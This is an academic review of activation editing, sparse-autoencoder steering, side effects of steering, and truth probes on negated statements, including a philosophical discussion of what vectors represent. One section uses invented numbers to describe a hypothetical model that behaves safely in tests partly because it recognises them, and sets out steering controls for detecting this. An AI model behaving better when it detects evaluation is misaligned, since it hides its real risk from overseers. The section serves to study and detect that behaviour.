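Here $x$ is the prompt about Paris, $x'$ is the sentence about Tokyo, and the rows of $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The edit takes the components along these vectors from the Tokyo activation and everything else from the Paris activation. If $W$ has the single row $(1, 0)$, the Paris activation is $(2, 1)$ and the Tokyo activation is $(-3, 4)$, then the result is $(-3, 1)$.

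Two scores measure the result:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the model gives the second city's value for the target attribute, such as "Asia".
- **Iso**, short for isolation, is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the first city's value for another attribute, such as "French". Huang and colleagues average it over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. Iso compares only answers, so it also penalises changes that should follow from the edit. For example, if the edit moves Paris to Japan, Iso penalises changing the city's continent from Europe to Asia.

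An overall score near 50 is not evidence that a method has separated any properties, because an edit that did nothing would also score about 50, with Iso close to 100% and Cause close to zero.

### Ways of choosing what to swap

The simplest method swaps the whole vector. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

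$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

Each entry of $f$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_2$ is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2 + \|f\|_1$$

over many stored vectors. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector. The second is the sum of the features' values, and it pushes most of them to zero. Huang and colleagues used 16,384 features for vectors with 4,096 dimensions. Since training uses no labels, they then had to train a linear classifier to find the features that predicted each attribute.

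Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from the model's answers, here trains $W$ for a high Cause score. Huang and colleagues' method, multi-task distributed alignment search, adds a penalty whenever the swap changes an answer about another attribute. This resembles Harding's penalty for disturbing protected properties, but it uses the model's later layers instead of probes.

The table gives the overall scores across all five kinds of entity, first on entities not used in training and then on prompts not used in training. The last two columns show how the score breaks down for new cities:

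| Method | Overall, new entities | Overall, new prompts | Cause, new cities | Iso, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Linear probe trained for erasure | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Selected entries of the vector | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| The same search, also trained to protect other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

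Swapping the whole vector scored 40.5 on new entities and 39.5 on new prompts. A swap that transferred every attribute would score about 50, so the lower figures suggest that many of the model's answers matched neither entity.

The sparse autoencoder did no better overall than leaving the vector alone. For a city's language, its features had an Iso of 91.8% but a Cause of 5.0%, so intervening on them rarely changed anything. Entanglement could explain this, but so could a poor choice of features. The autoencoder also rebuilds vectors imperfectly, and these errors can change the model's answers regardless of which features are chosen.

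Training the search to protect other attributes raised Iso for new cities from 51.3% to 89.8% but lowered Cause from 73.0% to 57.1%. The ordinary search must therefore have changed the target partly by using components that also carried other attributes. Methods that swapped more dimensions generally changed the target more often but preserved the other attributes less often.

### The pairs that resisted separation

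With the ordinary search, editing any attribute of a city also tended to change its continent and time zone. The protective training largely prevented this and separated language from continent, but it could not fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude. On new prompts, the ordinary search changed a city's language 54% of the time, with an Iso of 28%. With the protective training, Iso rose to 90%, but the language changed only 20% of the time.

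Country and language go together in the text, because most cities in a country share a main language. Latitude and longitude are harder to explain this way. Huang and colleagues included them as a weakly correlated pair whose answers are both numbers. Perhaps the model stores both coordinates along overlapping directions or uses the same later steps to turn either into a number.

The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that used labels or the model's answers, even though these methods had different training goals. This makes it more likely that the difficulty comes from the model. But all five methods choose either entries of the vector or linear directions, at the last token of the entity's name, so a non-linear edit or an edit at several positions might still separate the pairs.

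Because Iso is an average, it can hide one attribute that an edit often changes by mistake. With the protective training, the latitude edit in new cities had an Iso of 91.4%, averaged over five other attributes. If every failure concerned longitude, the model would have preserved longitude only 57% of the time.

Entanglement also varied between layers. For the country a city is in, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked. An experimenter who tested only layer 8 could easily have mistaken a limit of that layer for a limit of the whole model.

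A low score doesn't always indicate entanglement. On Nobel laureates not used in training, the protective method changed the birth year only 2% of the time, although it changed the gender 78% of the time. A model can store each person's birth year as a separate fact, without a common direction that a method could learn from some people and apply to others.

Later benchmarks have also been unfavourable to sparse autoencoders. According to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they suggest that the autoencoders generally do worse than simple supervised methods such as probes and differences between averages. Two of the benchmarks, AxBench and MIB, score one concept at a time, so they can show that an edit works but show little about how it affects other concepts.

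### Features that look separate

Mueller and colleagues therefore used a grammar to generate a dataset in which they could measure several concepts at once. It has 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

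They could also repeat some combinations more often to correlate two values, such as science and positive sentiment, in the sentences used to train the autoencoders. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed fixed throughout.

They compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder. One uses the ReLU formula above. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the largest features for each input (128 in this experiment) and sets the rest to zero. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of vectors instead of from single vectors.

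The researchers first asked how closely each feature tracked a single concept. For each feature, they trained classifiers to find its importance for predicting each of $n$ concepts, and scaled these importances to shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to 1. The feature's disentanglement score is

$$D = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log_n p_j$$

It is 1 when the feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 when it is equally useful for all of them.

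The autoencoders scored high on this measure, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly from the features. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier's performance generally levelled off only once it used about ten. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might fail to change its concept but would seldom affect other concepts.

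### What happened when the researchers steered them

To test this, they found the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They rebuilt the vector and added back the autoencoder's original error, so that only the chosen feature changed. If $f_i$ is the feature's old value, $f_i'$ its new value and $d_i$ its column of $W_2$, the edit is

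$$h \mapsto h + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

This is ordinary steering along $d_i$, except that the strength depends on the input. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. The log-odds of a value are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is present to the probability that it is absent.

Let $\Delta_j$ be the change for value $j$ when the researchers steer the feature for value $i$. The selectivity of that feature is

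$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_j|}$$

where the sum covers all the values of the other concepts. Unlike the selectivity score of Canby and colleagues, this ratio has no upper limit. It is 1 when the change in the target is as large as all the side effects together.

The table gives the mean selectivity. The correlations are those between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training sentences:

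| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These numbers are easy to misread because the sum includes many side effects. A feature for science can affect seven other values: two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. If its selectivity were 0.25, the average side effect would be 57% as large as the intended change, compared with 17% at a selectivity of 0.84. So even the best average in the table allows for noticeable side effects, and a feature with the worst average is barely specific to its target.

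Some individual features did much better, with selectivities of up to 1.29. The correlation in the training sentences had no consistent effect, lowering mean selectivity for the Top-K autoencoder in Pythia-70M and raising it in Gemma-2-2B.

The steering formula helps explain why the first measurements were a poor guide. The disentanglement score depends on when a feature is active, which the autoencoder's first matrix, $W_1$, determines. The effect of steering depends on the direction $d_i$ and on how the later layers respond to it. A feature could be active only in sentences about science and still add a direction that overlaps with the readouts for sentiment and tense.

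Mueller and colleagues also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the final probes. The changes in the target became larger, but selectivity generally fell slightly.

They checked that the final probes performed close to chance on every concept except their own, so a sentiment probe that actually detected tense can't explain the result. But they ran this check on unedited vectors. Setting a feature to five times its highest natural value probably takes the vector well outside the model's usual range, where the later layers and the probes may not behave normally. Some of the side effects may therefore come from the strength of the edit rather than from overlap that matters in ordinary use.

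### Why additive effects can be unselective

The researchers next steered two features at once. They predicted the result by adding the changes that each feature had caused alone. These predictions explained nearly all of the variation in the actual results, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder tested, in both models.

It may seem odd that features with so many side effects should combine so neatly. But for a linear readout $w$, additivity is automatic:

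$$w\cdot(h + \alpha u + \beta v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\,(w\cdot u) + \beta\,(w\cdot v)$$

The total effect is the sum of the two separate effects, whatever the angles between $u$, $v$ and $w$. Selectivity, however, requires $w \cdot v$ to be zero whenever $w$ reads a concept that $v$ is not supposed to change.

An invented example shows the difference:

| Edit | Change in sentiment | Change in tense |
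|---|---|---|
| Steer the sentiment feature | +3 | +2 |
| Steer the tense feature | +1 | +4 |
| Steer both | +4 | +6 |

The effects add up exactly, so $R^2$ would be 1, yet each feature moves both concepts. The formula shows that even two steering vectors pointing in the same direction would have additive effects on a linear readout. Additivity therefore doesn't imply that the features act on separate parts of the activation space, although Mueller and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they do. The result does suggest that, for these edits, the path from the edited layer to the final probes is close to linear.

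Additivity offers a way to build a selective edit from unselective ones, but only for side effects that somebody has measured. If the effects in the table also scale with the strength of the edit, a researcher could steer the sentiment feature at full strength and the tense feature at minus one half. The tense would stay the same, since $2 - 4/2 = 0$, and the sentiment would still rise by 2.5.

### Side effects that follow related concepts

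Sentiment and tense are largely unrelated. Side effects might be larger between concepts that people also associate with each other, and two studies from 2026 found that they are.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) studied two axes that social scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate short dilemmas with one answer for each end of an axis, then selected the final set by hand. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to support replacing a company's religious holidays with elective ones. They measured a model's position by the probabilities it gave to the two answers, and they made steering vectors from the average difference between the activation vectors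 for those answers.

Their entanglement ratio compares the movement along the two axes:

$$E = \frac{|\text{change along the other axis}|}{|\text{change along the intended axis}|}$$

For every step along the intended axis, the models moved roughly three quarters of a step along the other. The ratio was 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.77 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.81 for Qwen-3-4B. Adding a prompt that described a person from the target country lowered the ratios to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74. The ratio also depended on the setting. With both the prompt and the steering vector, Llama's was 0.36 in legal dilemmas and 0.83 in workplace ones.

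In the human survey data, countries' positions on the two axes have a correlation of 0.474. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models' entanglement mirrors this relationship. It may do so in part, but one axis accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other, so societies often differ much more along one axis than the other. The steering vectors may mix the two properties for a simpler reason. If the secular answers in the dilemmas also tended to express individual freedom, the average difference between answers would contain both properties, regardless of how the model stored them.

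Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, could predict side effects from how a model normally relates concepts. After each sentence of a short story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They used the ratings to map the emotions, so that emotions with similar ratings lay close together. Distances on this map had a correlation of 0.93 with distances from human ratings of emotion words.

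Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The correlation between the side effect and closeness on the map was 0.65 across pairs of emotions and 0.42 across pairs of themes. Squared, these correlations mean that closeness accounted for about 42% of the variation in side effects between emotions and 18% between themes. The map can therefore help show where to look for side effects, but they still have to be measured.

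Some of these changes are arguably correct. A reader who finds a story sadder than before should usually find it less happy too. The rise in anger follows less clearly from the increased sadness, because many sad stories contain no anger.

Relatedness only partly explained the side effects. When Bigelow and colleagues steered a set of arbitrary concepts with no clear structure, the intended effects were smaller and the side effects larger than for emotions. Side effects also depended on the steering method. Steering along the average difference between two groups of texts caused smaller side effects than steering along probe directions, but its largest effects on the target were also smaller.

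### Side effects on behaviour

Developers usually want to steer behaviours such as refusal, which are broader than single concepts. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the models to answer harmful requests, to make fewer things up or to show less bias. After each intervention, they measured the other target behaviours and ten behaviours they never targeted, including reasoning, moral judgement and sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user).

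Earlier work on steering refusal had mostly looked for side effects in reasoning or in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Siu and colleagues found relatively small changes in both, but larger ones in sycophancy, in anthropomorphism (where a model describes itself as if it were human), and in target behaviours other than the one being steered. A developer who checked only reasoning scores could therefore have concluded that an intervention had few side effects. But the tests of social behaviour used only 110 prompts each. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, that gives a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so small shifts could be chance.

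In both models, removing the average difference between two groups of prompts was the most effective method overall but had the most side effects. Many of the best compromises between effectiveness and side effects came from conditional steering, which edits the vector only when the prompt resembles those the edit is meant for. This is useful to developers because it leaves unrelated conversations unchanged. It is less useful for testing what a model represents, because the edit still doesn't separate the target from other properties in the same vector when it is applied.

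The choice of layer also affects side effects. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) divided the intended change in a token's probability by how much steering disturbed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. When steering Gemma-2-2B's answers to sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 but zero at layer 13, which is in the middle of the model, where researchers often steer by default.

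Across concepts, this efficiency was higher when the logit lens could already recover the right answers from the model's intermediate vectors, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. But unrelated prompts mainly reveal general disturbance, so an edit to a city's country could score well on them even if it also changed the language of every city.

Steering can also succeed on its target but do worse on the task it was meant to help. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could help models decide when to use a software tool, ask for missing information or decline. In Qwen3-8B, one steering method produced the right decision 42.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for a written instruction, but its score for successful follow-up was 16.25%, compared with 24.5% for the instruction. In all three models tested, prompting beat every steering method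 on follow-up and on obeying instructions about the form of an answer.

### Suppressing the signal of being tested

A developer that releases a model usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. Suppose a system card reports that a model acts harmfully in 2% of safety tests (all numbers here are invented). The developer finds a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active when a prompt looks like a test. Steering against this feature raises the rate of harmful behaviour to 10%, while steering against each of 50 random features in the same way never raises it above 4%.

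The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, in which case the original 2% understates the risk in ordinary use. Alternatively, the edit may have weakened the model's refusals or its ability to notice harm. The 2% may then be accurate, and the 10% applies only to a damaged model that nobody will deploy.

If the chosen feature were no different from the 50 random ones, it would have about a 2% chance of producing the largest effect of all 51. The rise is therefore unlikely to come merely from disturbing the model by that amount.

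This check matters because general disturbance can be substantial. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model away from mathematical concepts in texts where they were relevant. Another model judged the change in how much the texts were about the concept, scoring it −0.18 for the concept's direction and −0.11 for random directions. More than half of the apparent effect could therefore be produced without using the concept's direction.

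A fair comparison between the target and random features also requires edits of the same size, or random features that are equally active on the same prompts. In the Top-K autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues trained, about 98% of the features were zero in Pythia-70M and 99% in Gemma-2-2B. If a developer suppressed features by setting them to zero, the edit would not change most random features, and the target would look special merely because it was active.

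Even a fair comparison leaves the second interpretation open. Safety tests often contain staged temptations and harmful requests, so a feature that is active on them may also carry information about danger, deceit or fiction. It might also overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse, which few random features will do. The high disentanglement scores in the experiment on voice and tense show that a feature's apparent meaning doesn't rule out such an overlap.

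In Feng and colleagues' experiment on QwQ-32B, for example, the edit easily passed the comparison with random neurons. But about half of the refusals it had removed returned when they protected the refusal direction from the edit.

The developer could make a more informative comparison by steering against features for the rival explanations, such as those active on harmful requests, suspicious claims or fictional scenarios, and checking whether harmful behaviour rises as much. The developer could also apply the original edit to harmful requests from ordinary use that show no sign of being a test. If the model also complies with more of these requests, the edit is probably weakening its refusals in some other way.

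A third option is to repeat the edit while holding the refusal reading fixed at the edited layer. The reading is left free to change in later layers, because detecting a test may strengthen the model's refusal there.

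## What a vector represents when two properties cannot be separated

The best edits to Llama2-7B could not fully separate a city's country from its language. Ordinary text distinguishes these two properties, since Austria and Germany are different countries that share a language, so a better edit might still separate them. But if two properties have coincided in all the text a model has processed, better edits won't help, and it is unclear whether there is anything left to discover about which property the vector represents.

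### A model that has never met "not"

Suppose a small language model is trained only on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", each followed by the word "correct" or "incorrect". The model learns to predict the right word, and a probe on one of its layers perfectly separates the true statements from the false ones. The vector at that layer might represent whether the statement is true, or it might represent whether the city lies in the country named. These are different properties, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris doesn't lie in the country named. But the training text never includes the word "not", so the two properties have had the same value in every statement the model has processed.

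The first property is truth, $T$, and the second is the match, $M$. On the inputs the model has been given, probes for $T$ and $M$ have identical training labels, so any probe predicts both equally well. Edits cannot separate the two properties either. To test whether the model uses $T$, an edit would have to satisfy Harding's ablate condition for $T$ and her control condition for $M$, but both conditions concern the same probes. A very small edit could satisfy both, but it would change $M$ exactly as much as $T$. SPLICE would have to remove the vector's covariance with $T$ while preserving an identical covariance with $M$.

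Negated statements would separate truth from whether the city and country match, because a negated statement is true exactly when they don't match. But it's not obvious what the vector represented before anyone tried such statements. There may be no fact of the matter, the answer may depend on how the model uses the vector, or the vector may represent a compound of both properties.

### Indeterminate content

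Harding suggests that when two properties are correlated in the training data, failing to edit one without changing the other may show that it is indeterminate which of them the vectors represent. The failure has to occur in both directions. In the experiment on BERT's vectors for biographies, erasing profession damaged information about gender much more than erasing gender damaged information about profession, so that pair would be a poor candidate for indeterminacy.

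For Harding, claims about representation help explain how a system performs a task, and a task includes a particular set of inputs. On the imaginary model's inputs, "the vector represents truth" and "the vector represents the match" predict the same result for every probe and every edit, so neither explains anything that the other doesn't. The indeterminacy also depends on the task, because the two claims make different predictions if we add negated statements.

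One objection is that there may be a fact about which property the vector represents even if we lack evidence of it. The evidence might lie in the system's history, and philosophers have long argued about a similar case. When a certain cell in a frog's retina fires, the frog's tongue darts out and usually catches a fly. Jerry Fodor argued that if every small dark moving thing in the history of frogs had been a fly, natural selection could not make the cell represent flies rather than small dark things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and two properties that always occur together can have different effects. Frogs survived because they swallowed something nutritious, and its being small and dark did not nourish them.

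### The correlation that explains success

Shea builds a theory of content on this idea. A system performs what he calls a task function when it reliably produces an outcome in varied circumstances and evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival has reinforced that behaviour. The system's components carry correlational information about many conditions. A component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps to explain how the system performs its task functions, and this explanation doesn't depend on a further correlation between that condition and something else. Shea calls the information carried by such a correlation unmediated explanatory information.

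His toy example is a device that travels along a line until it reaches a power source. It has four internal components:

| Component | What it correlates with |
|---|---|
| $r$ | The device's position on the line |
| $t$ | The location of a power source |
| $\delta = t - r$ | The distance from the device to the power source |
| $a$, computed from $\delta$ | The velocity at which the device moves |

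At first, $t$ varies randomly between journeys. A recharge then fixes its value, so $t$ comes to correlate with the location of the source. Together, the four correlations explain how the device reaches the source from any starting point.

Now suppose light falls on the workbench from one side and gets dimmer along the line. The component $r$ then correlates with brightness as well as position. Brightness could also help explain the device's success, but only if we add that brightness varies with position. Its role is therefore mediated by position, so $r$ represents position.

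Shea also offers a fallible test. If $r$ indicates the right position 95% of the time, raising this to 100% would make the device reach the source more often. Strengthening the correlation between $r$ and brightness would help less, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

This theory can rule out some properties that coincide perfectly. Suppose that in the imaginary model's training data, the true statements are also the ones whose city and country appear together most often on web pages. This frequency explains the model's success only if we add that people usually mention a city along with its own country, so under this theory the vector doesn't represent it. But the theory may not be able to choose between truth and the match between city and country. A statement without "not" is true because its city is in the country it names, and both properties explain equally directly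 why "correct" was the right answer. The test doesn't help either, because strengthening the vector's correlation with one property strengthens its correlation with the other.

Shea accepts some indeterminacy of this kind. In the toy device, $t$ could represent the location of a power source or the location of something worth reaching. The device is so simple that nothing it does or encounters distinguishes the two, and he thinks a theory should not give the device's components more precise contents than that.

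The result also depends on the task. If a model's task is to predict ordinary web text, how often two names appear together is directly relevant to its success, so the theory would no longer exclude that property. Harding points out that current models are trained in several stages with different objectives, which makes it harder to say what their task functions are.

### One vehicle for two purposes

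A single vehicle can also have two contents at once if different parts of a system use it for different purposes. In Shea's simplest example, fireflies use another firefly's flash to find a receptive female, and predators use the same flash to find a small, nutritious insect.

The same can happen inside one animal. When the worm *C. elegans* feels pressure at its front end, it makes a balancing movement by reflex. This movement would interfere with crawling forward, so the nerve signal that drives the worm forward also cancels the reflex. The same signal serves as a command to the muscles and as information to the reflex that the worm is moving forward. Similarly, many attention heads and neurons in a transformer read the same vector, and they may use it for different information.

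A vehicle that is used in several ways doesn't always have several contents, though. People can compare the number of tones they hear with the number of objects they see, apparently because a single signal in the brain tracks both. Shea argues that this signal represents number in general, because this explains how people make the comparison better than separate contents for tones and objects would.

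His example of two properties in one group of neurons comes from an experiment by Mante and colleagues. A macaque monkey watches a field of moving red and green dots while a symbol on the screen indicates whether to judge their main colour or their main direction of motion. The monkey answers by moving its eyes to one of two targets. A population of neurons in its prefrontal cortex gathers evidence about both properties, along two different dimensions of activity. On colour trials, the colour dimension drives the choice, and the information about motion is still present but has little or no effect. On motion trials, the roles are reversed.

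Shea rejects the view that the population represents only the property that matters on each trial and merely correlates with the other, because this leaves out the difference that the same neural states make on the other kind of trial. If he is right, an editing experiment could easily mislead. Someone who erased the motion information only on colour trials would see almost no change in the monkey's choices, and might conclude that the population doesn't represent motion.

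Mante and colleagues could identify colour and motion as two separate contents because they varied independently and each determined the reward on some trials. If the mostly red displays had always moved left and the red target had always been on the left, both rules would have led to the same eye movements. The monkey would then have been in the same position as the model whose data never included "not".

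### A compound of both properties

The idea that a vector represents a compound suits networks that are short of room, such as the toy networks that merged two features into one direction and discarded the difference between them. But there are several possible compounds of truth and the match, and they all agree on statements without "not". In the last column, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1:

| Statement | True | City lies in the country named | Both | At least one | Sum |
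|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | No | No | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |

The compound answer therefore adds three candidates to the original two, and the familiar inputs can't distinguish any of the five.

Shea argues against contents of the "at least one" kind. A state $R$ always makes a disjunction at least as probable as either of its parts:

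$$P(C_1 \text{ or } C_2 \mid R) \;\geq\; P(C_1 \mid R)$$

If a cell represented whatever it correlated with most strongly, the frog's cell would represent "a fly or a pellet", because adding an alternative always produces an equally good or better candidate. Shea replies that arbitrary disjunctions are poor explanations. If a population of frogs happens to live on three species of fly, the fact that they catch flies explains their survival better than the fact that they catch "species one, two or three".

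He bases another reason on how components work together. The monkey's colour signal might represent that most of the dots are red, or that the overall density of colour is mostly red. The signal for the type of trial might likewise represent that the reward depends on the majority of dots, or that it depends on the density. The two signals explain the monkey's choices well if both concern the majority or both concern the density. But if each signal had an either-or content, one could concern the majority and the other the density, which would explain the choices badly.

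These arguments are weaker against the sum. A direction that merges toxicity with negative sentiment tracks something like general unpleasantness, a single graded property that could well explain how a network does its task.

A compound content also differs from an indeterminate one. If the vector definitely represents "at least one of truth and the match", a positive reading for "Paris is not in France" is correct. If it is indeterminate whether the vector represents truth or the match, there is no definite answer to whether that reading is correct.

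### Truth probes and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran a version of this experiment on a real model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained truth probes on six sets of statements, using vectors from a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. According to Yetman, the probes classified 72.2% to 97.3% of the original statements correctly. Their accuracy collapsed once the statements contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth only in statements like those used for training.

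Unlike in the thought experiment, truth and the match coincided only in the probes' training data, because LLaMA's own training text contained the word "not" many times. The collapse shows what the probes detected, but LLaMA could still have represented truth along a direction that the probes did not detect.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let $T$ and $M$ be +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let $P$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, so that $T = PM$. Suppose the model stores all three along perpendicular directions $a$, $b$ and $c$:

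$$h = \bar h + T a + M b + P c$$

Among affirmative statements $T$ and $M$ are equal, so the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements points along $a + b$. Apart from a constant for each kind of statement, the reading along that direction is

$$T\,(\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2) \ \text{ for affirmative statements}, \qquad T\,(\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2) \ \text{ for negated ones}$$

The probe works on both negated and non-negated statements if $a$ is longer than $b$, but it ranks negated statements in exactly the wrong order if $b$ is longer. Its direction combines truth and the match, even though the model stores them separately.

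*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes three perpendicular directions in Llama-2 for statements about cities. One separates true statements from false ones, another separates affirmative statements from negated ones, and the third indicates whether a statement would be true with any negation removed.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested truth probes across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

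Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the vectors lay along two directions. The first indicates truth for all statements, while the second indicates truth for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. At layer 7 they accounted for about 10% and 38% of the variation, respectively. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the first accounted for more than the second. Bürger and colleagues had analysed only layer 12 and proposed that models encode truth in a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues think layer 12 is just a point in the model's transition from the second direction to the first.

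Poulis and colleagues say the direction that reverses captures the sentence's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. But polarity alone can't separate true affirmative statements from false ones, because they all have the same polarity. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) puts each fact in all four forms shown in the table above, then takes the difference between true and false statements, once for affirmative statements and once for negated ones. In the simple model, these differences are $2(a+b)$ and $2(a-b)$. Adding them gives a multiple of $a$, the direction for truth, and subtracting them gives a multiple of $b$, the direction for the match, which the paper calls the polarity direction.

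One result from Levinstein and Herrmann doesn't fit this picture well. According to Yetman, their probes still failed on negated statements after training on all the affirmative versions along with other negated examples. If LLaMA had a strong general truth direction at the layers they studied, this training should have helped the probes find it. Perhaps the direction was still weak there, as it was in the early layers of Llama-3.1.

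Yetman defends such probes by arguing, from a comparison with vision, that they still provide indirect information about truth. Neurons in the brain's first visual area directly indicate patterns of light on the retina, and the brain uses them as information about objects.

This defence works within the range where the correlation holds. If half of the statements are affirmative and half are negated, with true and false statements equally common in each half, the match is uncorrelated with truth. A probe that detects only the match then gives no information about truth on that wider range of inputs, even indirectly. The link between light on the retina and objects is much more dependable.

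Yetman also argues that if two contents turn out to be inseparable, we still learn something important about how the system works. This seems right, and the finding can be useful even if nobody can say which property the vector represents. For example, if truth and the match between city and country were tied together in a model, we could predict that it would tend to accept "Paris is not in France".

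Finding a clear truth direction in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes with models' own answers about negated geographic statements. The probes separated true from false statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. For the answers, the paper reports $d'$, the difference between the average responses to true and false statements in units of their spread. For the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, $d'$ was 0.80 and −0.88 respectively. If the responses follow normal distributions, OLMo 2 favoured the true statement in about 71% of random true-false pairs and Apertus in about 27%. Supervised fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, while the probes' AUROC stayed at 1.

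Apertus's reversed answers would be expected if its answers depended partly on whether the place names belong together. If what a vector represents depends on how the model uses it, the base model's vectors may not have represented truth for this task, even though they carried full information about it, and may have come to represent it only when fine-tuning changed how the model used them. If carrying the information is enough, the vectors represented truth from the start.

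Negated statements also don't separate truth from every other property. A simple statement about a city, with or without "not", is true exactly when it agrees with a fact the model has memorised. Arithmetic and counting tasks can separate truth from agreement with memorised facts. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were reliable mainly when the model recalled facts, and failed when it had to compute and store intermediate results. Some other property will still coincide with truth across all the statements researchers use, however many kinds they include.

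### Does content depend on success?

Robert Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, objects that Shea ties content too closely to success. In his view, cognitive science tries to explain why people's behaviour differs from what chance would predict. For example, when people answer questions about a page they have read, their answers correlate with the text. Psychologists want to explain that correlation whether or not anyone counts the answers as a success, just as meteorologists explain hurricanes without explaining why they are bad.

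Some behaviour doesn't count as success or failure. For example, people who see the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it become more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. An explanation of this effect would probably involve representations, but it's hard to say what the person succeeded or failed at.

Rupert considers several replies on Shea's behalf. One defines success by the person's own goals, but goals already have content, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Another is that a state gets its content from successful behaviour and keeps it when it contributes to other behaviour. Rupert answers that Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, which it may not do in the odd cases. A third reply is that each part of the brain computes a definite function, which determines what counts as a correct output. Rupert doubts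 that the brain's noisy, constantly shifting processes are so definite.

The objection has less force for language models, because their training includes an exact measure of success. It still applies to habits that training never directly rewarded. The exactness of a model's computation also does not make the third reply succeed because, as Harding notes, we can know precisely what function the network computes and still know very little about how it handles properties such as truth.

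Yetman also thinks success is the wrong requirement, for a different reason. A driver who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently get lost, but is still using the map. Yetman therefore requires only that the information support robust behaviour related to the property, whether or not that behaviour succeeds.

Rupert proposes replacing the search for a single basis of content with a statistical question. Researchers would measure how strongly a state has correlated with each candidate property in the past, and ask how much of the variation in behaviour each correlation explains. This avoids the notion of success, but no statistical analysis could separate the contributions of properties that have always coincided, because their past correlations with the state are equal.

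### What an experiment could settle

Experiments can show whether a model has separate directions for truth and for the match between city and country, and which of them affects its answers. A researcher could run a model on "Paris is not in Australia" and replace only the component along the match direction with its value from "Paris is not in France". The model's answer should stay the same if it depends on truth and flip if it depends on the match. The model wouldn't normally produce the edited vector, because it would indicate a true, negated statement whose city is in the country named. The researcher would therefore have to check that any change in the answer wasn't caused by this unnatural combination.

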